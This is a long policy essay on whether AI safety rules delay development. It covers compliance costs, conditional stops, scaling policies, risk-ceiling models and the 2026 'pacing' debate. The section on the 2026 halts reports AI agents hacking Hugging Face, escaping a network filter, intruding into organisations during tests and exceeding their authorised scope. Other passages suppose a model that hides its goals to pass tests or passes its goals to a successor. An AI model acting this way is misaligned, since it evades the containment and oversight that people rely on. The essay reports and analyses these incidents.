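The memo's method for estimating the cost of internal evaluations matters more for the question of delay. It assumes that a team of five would work for three months on the smallest model and 5.3 months on the largest, on top of the testing companies already do, and converts that time into salaries. For the largest model, the company would spend €644,000 whether the evaluations ran alongside training or had to finish before it could use the model, but in the second case it would also lose more than five months. The memo calls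 the cost negligible in both cases, since it does not address which would apply.

### Release dates and time spent on testing

If a company launches a model in the United States and holds it back from the EU, the gap gives some idea of how long European law delays customers' access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives 3 September 2026 as the date the company placed the model on the EU market, which was also the day of the American launch.

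One model isn't enough to establish a pattern. The gap of zero may mean that the EU's requirements took no extra time, but OpenAI may instead have finished its European paperwork before launching anywhere. Any delay would then have affected every country equally, and the comparison would not show it.

Earlier delays in EU releases had more to do with privacy than with safety. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023, but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. European customers had to wait those four months, but the delay had no obvious effect on the development of Google's next model.

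In China, officials directly imposed a longer delay. Regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Baidu announced an improved version of the underlying model, ERNIE 3.5, in June 2023, about two months before the public could use the chatbot freely. The assessment evidently delayed the chatbot's public release far more than it delayed Baidu's research.

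The wait also got shorter. Abiri reports that once the documentation was standardised, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, and that 346 services had registered by March 2025. The first delay under a new rule may therefore be a poor guide to later ones, because part of it comes from officials and companies working out what the rule requires, which they need to do only once.

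Abiri uses cases like these to argue that good regulation causes little delay and sometimes speeds things up. Some of his other evidence is weaker. Britain's financial regulator let selected firms test new products in a supervised "sandbox", which shortened the average time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the 40% is a comparison with the regulator's normal process, so it doesn't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. The firms that completed the tests may also have attracted more investment because they were more promising to begin with.

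The time companies spend testing models before release varies a lot even without any change in the law. OpenAI spent much of the six months before GPT-4's launch testing it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that, because of competition, the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. A law requiring at least one month of testing would have added no delay for GPT-4 and several weeks for the newer models. A testing rule would therefore cause the most delay when competition is most intense, because that is when companies would otherwise rush their testing most.

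### Approval in other industries: drugs and nuclear power

Economists have studied the effects of regulation for much longer in other industries, and the best-known case is American drug approval. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a set period. Congress then required the agency's positive approval, along with evidence that the drug worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, reports that the number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active ingredient, fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict later numbers, and found no sign that the fall would have occurred without the law.

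Other things changed in the same years, which weakens this design. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because researchers had made the easier discoveries. The thalidomide disaster would have made companies more careful under any law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas partly addressed this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug, and the remaining decline had other causes.

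A doubling is far beyond any of the estimates for AI, but the 1962 drug law combined two features that today's AI laws lack. A company had to wait for an official's decision, and it had to prove a benefit through trials on patients, which take years however much the company spends. An unapproved drug is also of little use to its owner, while an unreleased AI model can help build its successor. The drug studies are therefore a reasonable warning about a licensing system that covered training or internal use, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of a duty to publish a safety policy.

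Nuclear power is the other standard example of an industry that regulation is said to have crippled. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for a 2016 study. American costs rose steeply for reactors begun from the late 1960s on, and many of those still under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 were among the most expensive. In South Korea, costs fell as the country built more reactors. All seven countries regulated nuclear safety, so the existence of rules can't by itself explain the American increase. How the rules worked, and whether builders could repeat a standard design, must have made a large difference.

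A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. This gives Krishnan some support. Extra requirements can add supervision, inspection and idle time throughout an organisation, and together these can cost more than the safety equipment. Not all of the increase was due to safety rules, though, since badly managed projects also need more supervision.

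Some of the damage to American nuclear projects came from rules that changed during construction, which forced builders to redo finished work while they paid interest on their loans. An AI training run lasts only weeks or months, so a new law would rarely take effect during one, and retesting a model is much easier than rebuilding a wall. Data centres are construction projects and could face the same problem, but the safety and transparency laws don't regulate how companies build them.

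### Fixed costs and small firms: privacy and labour law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer match in one respect, because it regulates how software companies behave. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the regulation took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The fall in new apps was probably the greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

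Investors also reacted to the GDPR. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6%. The comparison covers only the law's first months, when uncertainty was greatest. Some investors may also have moved their money to American companies, which would exaggerate the difference.

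Neither study shows that the GDPR explains Europe's overall weakness in technology. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri summarises, blames it more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The GDPR could still have caused a sharp fall in deals, even if it isn't the main reason Europe had fewer deals to start with.

The results carry over badly to frontier AI because they mostly concern small companies that are barely surviving. An app developer who earns a few hundred euros a year will give up if compliance takes a week, but a company that spends billions on compute would not abandon its next model for that reason. The revenue threshold in the American state laws also exempts start-ups from most of the duties. The effect of the GDPR's limits on data use might carry over, however. Many apps had made their money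 from personal data, and the regulation restricted that income no matter how efficiently the developer handled the paperwork. A privacy or copyright rule that kept AI companies from using valuable training data could similarly slow them.

A revenue threshold can discourage firms just below it from innovating, as the employee threshold in French labour law illustrates. Many French regulations apply only once a firm has 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used administrative records and patents to study firms near that threshold. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below it. When demand for their products grew, firms just below the threshold increased their innovation less than others, presumably because success would have pushed them over it.

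The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data. In the model, the regulations worked like a tax of roughly 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5%. The percentage loss was about twice the tax rate, which supports Krishnan's point that the harm from rules can exceed their direct cost, though by far less than a factor of ten. Most of the lost innovations were small improvements, because a firm that expects a major breakthrough will accept the extra regulation, while one that expects a minor gain may stay at 49 employees to avoid it.

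OpenAI and Anthropic passed the $500 million revenue threshold long ago and can't avoid the rules by growing a little more slowly. The French result is more relevant to a company with $450 million in revenue, or to one planning a training run just above 10^26 calculations. Such a company might put off a sale or shrink the run. That would delay a follower more than the leaders. It would change when a new level of capability is first reached only if the follower had been about to overtake the leaders.

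## Rules that stop work until a safety condition is met

The safety rules now in force mostly take up developers' staff time and let the work continue. A conditional stop has the same aim, but it forbids part of the work, such as training a model or using it inside the company, until the developer meets a safety condition. While the stop is in force, it delays development just as a mandated pause would.

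The delay depends on how hard the condition is to meet and how early the company starts working on it. Suppose a company may not continue training until it has protected its model against theft, and the protection takes five months to build. A company that began six months before the rule took effect loses no time, and one that began four months before loses a month. If nobody knows how to build the protection, the stop is indefinite. Unlike a six-month pause, a conditional stop has no fixed length, so legislators have to guess at the state of safety research to predict how long it will last.

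The people who write these rules also have to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. A rule can let work continue until a test reveals a danger, or forbid it until someone shows that it is safe. Both kinds of rule would stop the same models if tests were perfect. With today's tests, the first will probably let some dangerous models through, and the second may hold back safe ones for years.

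### Stopping when a test reveals a danger

Six months after the open letter of 2023, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a pause that would begin when a model failed a test instead of on a chosen date. Evaluators would check every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, stop developing or deploying similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. Other developers would hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would contain the model, work out why it failed and try to make it safer.

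A developer that finds a danger loses less ground by admitting it, because competitors have to stop too. But this also means a lagging company might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law that a regulator enforces. The shared auditor would test everyone's models and decide when work could resume. Alaga and Schuett think this option best balances the good of society with what developers might accept. They doubt that developers would sign a binding contract, and point out that a company could break one and pay the penalty. A pact among competitors to stop work might also violate antitrust law. Separate agreements with an outside body might avoid that problem.

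The proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a test result has to be, which models count as similar, or how safe a model must become before work resumes. These details would determine almost all of the delay. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but people who agree with that could still disagree about whether any existing model has such capabilities.

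### Stopping until a regulator approves

In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim (2023) called on every country to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with veto power had reviewed it. Standards would sort future models into those that are banned, those that need approval and those that developers can release freely. The bans would have no fixed end date, but experts could relax them in one area at a time as they came to agree that certain kinds of system were safe.

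Manheim did not support an immediate temporary pause. In his view, nobody had clear criteria for one, the companies and countries that would have to comply had not agreed to it, and no one could monitor it. He therefore wanted governments to set up the regulator first and to start tracking large models at once.

*Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate Manheim wrote for, compares this regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration. The burden of proof is similar, but Manheim's rule would apply earlier, to training as well as release.

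Alexander expects strict regulators to err by preventing good things along with bad ones. He writes that the United States has avoided a major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975 by building no nuclear plants until 2023. Neither claim is quite right, because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and dozens of reactors already under construction opened after 1975. Still, almost no plant that companies planned after 1975 has opened. If AI regulators behaved the same way, progress might slow enormously or stop. Alexander thinks a person who fears human extinction should perhaps accept that.

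Other stops have ended quickly. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett's contribution to the same debate, cites the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists knew how to contain the experiments, so they were able to agree on containment measures and end the moratorium the following year. AI developers have no agreed standard for showing that a model much more capable than today's is safe. Until they do, a rule that requires such proof keeps work stopped without anyone deciding to extend it.

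Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that "proven safe" doesn't specify what safety means, who defines it or how long the proof will take. The essay also argues that any safety assessment should count the benefits people lose while they wait, such as faster diagnosis of disease. A law could answer the first two questions by naming a test and a regulator. It could also set a deadline for the regulator's decision, but not for any scientific discovery that the proof depends on.

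A developer might also meet the condition with an unsafe model. Alexander notes that a model that hides its real goals could pass the regulator's tests, and that a capable enough one might be dangerous even inside the test environment. People who expect such models have reason to prefer a total stop, because a conditional one eventually gives an unsafe model official approval.

### Company scaling policies

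A company can also impose a conditional stop on itself. In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which sorted models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. If its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Under such a policy, a company never has to stop if it improves its safeguards fast enough.

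Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, so it looks more like a disclosure duty than the old one did.

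The change means the promise applies mainly when Anthropic would lose little by keeping it. In a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safeguards, Anthropic may carry on. But a company that stops alone may only let less careful rivals get ahead. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* raises the same concern about rules with too many loopholes.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, shows how briefly a threshold can delay a model when the company believes it has adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began to release the model two days later, less than four weeks after the warning.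 Only a small group of testers got access to its full hacking abilities.

Even under California's SB 53, a company can revise its published framework, so it can choose to drop a conditional stop that it wrote for itself.

### If-then pacing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a version of pacing that would take effect only if AI research becomes dangerously automated. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute away from that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers and build applications, or to make AI models safer and society better able to withstand attacks.

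IFP says progress under this arrangement might still be much faster than today's. It wants to prevent jumps in capability so frequent that nobody has time to respond, and it doesn't claim that current automation justifies a slowdown. For now, it recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates AI models, write guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would include the thresholds, the response to crossing each one, and the amount of human oversight that automated research requires.

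Like the rule on older models, this one might win over people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, since they expect no company to reach the threshold. But they may withdraw their support once a measurement comes close to it. As of August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggested that capability had begun to rise faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. A rule based on the speed of progress could apply under one of these measurements but not the other.

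The proposal is also weaker than a true conditional stop. Crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, and the government would use incentives. A company could presumably decline them and continue.

### A limit on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project proposes a direct limit on the risk each AI company may create. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an ordinary employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The government would combine their estimates and forbid any company to exceed a maximum risk, such as 1% a month. A company over the limit would have to slow down, withdraw a model or add safeguards until the combined estimate fell back within the limit.

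The group calls this 1% limit enormously high. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group chose 1% by asking what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China. In its example, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and regulation could reduce that to about 40%, spread over three companies.

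The total risk depends on how long the limit applies. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the combined risk is about 42% after 18 months, which is how long the group expects the most dangerous period to last at full speed. If the rule stretches that period to 30 months and the companies use their full allowance throughout, the combined risk is about 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to get stricter as it causes more delay, or the risk from the extra months will cancel much of the safety the delay was supposed to provide.

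The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit to fixed shares of compute mainly because of timing. Fixed shares provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater. A risk limit could leave a company alone early on and stop it when the assessors see serious danger.

A risk limit would also reward precautions other than going slowly. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor. A cap on compute would let the company keep using that model, as long as it used less compute for research. Under a risk limit, withdrawing the model would lower the company's estimated risk and might let other work continue. The company would also have a reason to choose a safer design that needed ten times as much compute, or to keep its models' reasoning in a form that people can read.

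The group's own list of weaknesses is long:

- The estimates are subjective, and the assessors may be wrong. METR already publishes a risk report on frontier companies, but it contains no numerical estimate of the kind this rule needs.
- Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and the group doubts that an institution could easily resist.
- A government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. It would be hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased, whereas anyone with access to the records can check a share of compute.
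- A company trying to keep this month's risk low has little reason to fund safety research that will pay off in several years.
- A monthly assessment may overlook the chance that a rival steals a model or trains its own on the outputs.

The government could also relax the limit. The AI Futures Project suggests doing so if China speeds up, much as Anthropic now makes its pauses depend on its lead. Work might then resume because a rival had advanced, even though the models were no safer than when work stopped.

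### How long a risk ceiling could stop work

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay. His model covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as his other calculations, which start when AI can fully automate software engineering. The rate at which catastrophe threatens is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*)

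Here *F* is the capability of the newest model and *F*′ is how fast capability is rising. *h*(*F*) is the danger of operating a model that capable, and *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves the danger from all later models. If the monthly rate of catastrophe is steady at λ, the chance of catastrophe within a month is 1 − e^(−λ).

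A halt to development sets *F*′ to zero and removes the danger of the next step, but the danger of the current model remains as long as the company keeps using it. A late halt can therefore raise the total risk. In a simplified case where the company resumes its old path after the halt and safety research continues at its usual rate, this happens if the halt starts in about month 16 or later. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little development remains that could benefit from new safety knowledge.

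Gan caps risk at λ = 0.0492 for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. A company that reaches the cap has to slow down and move the freed compute to safety research. At full speed, the companies don't reach the cap until month 13, and three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months. This fits the AI Futures Project's claim that a risk limit can avoid slowing early development.

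The length of the slowdown depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the ceiling so that his central estimate gives a delay of 12 months, about the time China would need to catch up if American frontier development halted. The delay rises to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Compute floors cause the same 12-month delay in all three cases, but how much risk they remove varies. A legislator can therefore fix either the delay or the risk in advance, but the other will be uncertain.

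The model also implies that no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Without safety research, the most capable AI model would have a λ of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even if it puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the central estimate, or 17.2 months in total. At 57% of that productivity, the work would take all 30 months the company has, which are the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

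A company can come close to this minimum by preparing before the ceiling requires it. In Gan's main policy, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. It then follows its original course of development, which now takes only an eighth of its larger stock of compute, and uses the rest for safety. The company keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

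Customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as the central estimate, a less restrictive policy would be enough. The company would stop for 7.5 months and then give customers about 39% of its compute, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

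These results rest on several guesses. Gan derives his central estimate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and treats that regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. He also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure λ, and that safety knowledge gained from weak models protects fully against stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models get stronger, his main policy fails even at the central estimate.

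Gan tried ten versions of how safety research might work. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering the chance of catastrophe by 74 percentage points to raising it by 24, while compute floors lowered it in every version, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling, which the AI Futures Project prefers, does best when its assumptions hold, but the cruder compute floors are more dependable in this model.

### The halts of 2026

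OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the second half of 2026, without any law that required it. These were the main halts up to the end of September:

| Company and period | What came before | What stopped | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | Pre-training and other research |
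| Anthropic, August | Its models' intrusions into three organisations during tests | Outside hacking tests, and the riskier environments in which models train | Several weeks | Other training, and releases |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | Work with less capable models |
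| OpenAI, from September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | Internal development, after the September halt |

OpenAI announced the August halt on the 18th, according to Axios' report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Path to Astra*, the company's own account, gives the date the large run restarted. OpenAI launched Astra six days later, so the halt did not keep that model from customers for long. It may have delayed a later model more, but OpenAI has published no estimate.

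Anthropic described its halt in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that badly configured tests had let its models break into real organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. It suspended only the activities closest to the problem, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

The September halt was the broadest, and reports differ about its cause. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced it to the agent that reached a chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume work only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and it resumed on 1 October.

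The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported from *The Wall Street Journal*, blocked the public release of a model that exceeded its instructions, but OpenAI's staff could continue working with it after the September halt ended.

OpenAI alone decided whether it had met its own condition in September. The halt lasted eleven days, perhaps because the engineers fixed the fault quickly or because the company set itself an easy standard. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, an auditor would have judged whether OpenAI had met the condition, and other developers with similar models would have stopped too. Instead, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's halt, and Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

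Anthropic weakened its policy in February, but it still suspended some training in the summer, and in November it announced the delay to its next flagship model. The newsletter Transformer's headline after the February change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was therefore premature. Companies evidently sometimes stop without a binding pledge, at least after a public embarrassment or when they expect the halt to be short.

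The summer and September halts mostly followed containment failures, in which a model reached systems it should not have been able to reach. Engineers can fix a network filter or a badly configured test in days or weeks. Showing that a model would behave well even when it could escape is an unsolved research problem, so a halt that required a company to show this could last for years.

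## Why debates about pausing treat the two as one

People who argue about pausing AI often treat compute caps, licences and reporting duties as a single policy. Sometimes this is because words like "pause" and "slowdown" can cover all of them. But some people group them deliberately, arguing that any delay helps a rival, that small rules lead to larger ones, that the same campaigners want both, or that audits and chip tracking prepare the way for a pause.

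### Five positions in the 2023 debate

The participants in the 2023 forum debate, including Manheim, Barnett and Belrose, all thought AI was dangerous, but according to Astral Codex Ten they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant. Scott Alexander sorted their views into five positions. A *simple pause* lasts a fixed time, such as six months. A *surgical pause* comes just before AI gets dangerous and lasts no longer than the lead over less careful rivals. A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have prepared, for example by setting up an agency that reviews large models. The other two positions were a total stop and no pause.

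Nobody defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. Alexander thought the letter was such a weak compromise that people signed it to show support for some other position.

The two kinds of policy are easiest to confuse in proposals for a regulatory pause. Supporters want a regulator, which sounds like a safety measure, but this regulator could refuse permission to train models. Barnett argued against most forms of pause but was willing to consider a licensing system. Manheim used the word "pause" for a proposed regulator that was close to a licensing system.

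After the debate, Manheim wrote that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms had been. He thought many opponents were arguing against something that supporters didn't want. But better definitions would not have ended the dispute. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, since people who expected AI to be safe by default saw little reason to pause.

### Three meanings of "pacing"

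On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

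Some reporters missed this distinction. A CNN story that 6abc ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) first reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and only then described their actual request. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used "pause", "pacing", "slowdown" and "throttling" within a few lines.

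The signatories didn't all want the same thing either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. One OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted a stronger statement, complained about the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that the public would take it to mean models escaping from test environments, while many signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose and thought this was right because it allowed more people to sign. Vague wording also makes it harder to tell what a campaign wants.

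The word stayed unclear when chief executives adopted it. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, but he wanted to limit the rate of "unchecked" progress. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. Slowing AI is therefore part of his aim, as a means to safety.

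Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, but his explanation was different. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* quotes him as saying that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'". He said progress should be slower than it could be because evaluations, monitoring and safety cases take time and resources, and that they are worth it. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.) He was describing delay as a side effect, since nothing in this explanation would require OpenAI to go more slowly if the same safeguards took no time.

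Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release what they developed. That would delay releases without slowing development. Amodei wanted to limit the pace, Altman accepted delay as a consequence of safeguards, and Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, yet news coverage that week reported that all three supported pacing.

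In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier but that "pacing" is still a better term than "pause". "Pacing" at least allows for speeds between zero and full speed.

### Any delay helps a rival

People who make this argument usually have China in mind as the rival. They assume that Chinese developers will not slow down and that the country with the most capable AI gains a large and lasting advantage. If they are right, each month that American companies lose brings China a month closer, whether they lose it to a compute cap or to paperwork.

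Politicians who responded to Amodei's essay relied on both assumptions. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, quote Senator John Cornyn, who said that developers were free to slow down but that their competitors, including America's adversaries, wouldn't. President Trump, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins with AI wins". Although he was answering a call for a slower pace, he also said in the same remarks that "we can put guardrails", and then complained of "negative forces" warning about things that would not happen.

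A week lost to an audit does shorten the American lead as much as a week lost to a pause, but a pause and a safety rule don't cause the same amount of delay. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months. A year-long halt might use up all of it, whereas the state laws now in force probably cause only days of delay. Someone who cares only about the lead therefore has a good reason to oppose a long pause by the United States alone, but only a weak reason to oppose a requirement to publish a safety policy.

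A country can also choose to use up its lead by pausing. In Alexander's example of a surgical pause, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West could pause for slightly less than two years, use the time for safety research, and still finish first. This requires knowing how long the lead is and when AI is about to become dangerous. Supporters of the idea admit they might get both wrong, so they suggest erring on the side of caution.

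In practice, the Trump administration rejected a slowdown but accepted some rules of conduct, and it had already accepted some delays to releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures mainly affected customers. In late September, the White House issued a voluntary accord with AI companies. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees.

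Americans feared that they would lose their lead by pacing AI development, but Beijing rejected the proposal for the opposite reason. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China called it a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, saw it as a way to preserve the American lead, describing it as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

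The newspaper had some basis for this. Amodei's plan combined slower AI development in the United States with limits on the chips that China can buy. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he also wanted stronger protection against model theft and against unauthorised training on American models' outputs. Chinese officials could reasonably object to these restrictions, but embedding evaluators in American AI companies does not slow Chinese companies.

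### SB 1047, as written and as described

California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of a safety bill that opponents said would slow AI. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The bill did not limit compute or require a pause. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train, along with costly modifications of them. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, protect its model against theft, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Before training began, the developer would also have needed a way to shut down every copy of the model under its control.

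One clause went further and barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. The developer also could not use such a model itself, except to train or evaluate that model. Because this conditional stop covered internal use, it could have kept a dangerous model from the researchers who would use it to build the next one.

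OpenAI told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. Some start-up investors warned that developers could go to jail. The bill never made it a crime to build a dangerous model. An early version made it perjury to lie to the state in certain documents, but legislators removed that penalty in August. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that programmers would avoid building on other people's models if the original developer had to be able to shut those models down. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

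The opponents still had a serious point, because nobody could say precisely what an "unreasonable" risk was, and a company that published its model for anyone to download couldn't control how people used it. Lawyers might therefore have advised against a release that the state would have allowed. But the delay would have come from that one vague clause, not from the audits or incident reports, so opponents could have asked to remove the clause and keep the rest.

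Newsom didn't call the bill a pause. His main objections were that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A rule based on how models are used, which he seemed to prefer, might have affected many more companies.

### Small rules lead to larger ones

On this argument, people who oppose a pause should also oppose a reporting duty, because what follows the duty matters more than what it requires. Once a government has an office that supervises AI, the office will ask for more powers, and each new rule will seem like a small step from the last.

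Barnett's contribution to the 2023 debate gives the best historical case. He listed restrictions that were supposed to be temporary but became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering. He also pointed to overly strict regulators, such as the US nuclear power regulator.

These examples show that a ban can outlast its original purpose, and that a regulator with the power to refuse permission may use it too often. They don't show that reporting duties turn into bans, since the test ban was a ban from the beginning and nuclear regulators could already refuse licences. Barnett's examples are a better argument against licensing than against transparency rules.

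The argument also requires the small rule to make the large one more likely. In California, legislators first moved in the other direction, passing the weaker SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 has no yearly audit, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Pressure to strengthen the law grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but the same pressure might have arisen without SB 53.

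Amodei's own views have moved in the direction that opponents fear. In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that transparency legislation was "the right place to start". At the time, he considered it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. By September he wanted to limit the pace, and in November he outlined a law that would do so. He attributed the change to faster progress, driven by AI's growing role in building its successors, and to the Hugging Face hack. Transparency rules might still have contributed, since it is easier to call for a limit when companies have to publish alarming findings. But in that case people would have been persuaded by the findings, and it is hard to object to a rule on the grounds that it lets people learn something important.

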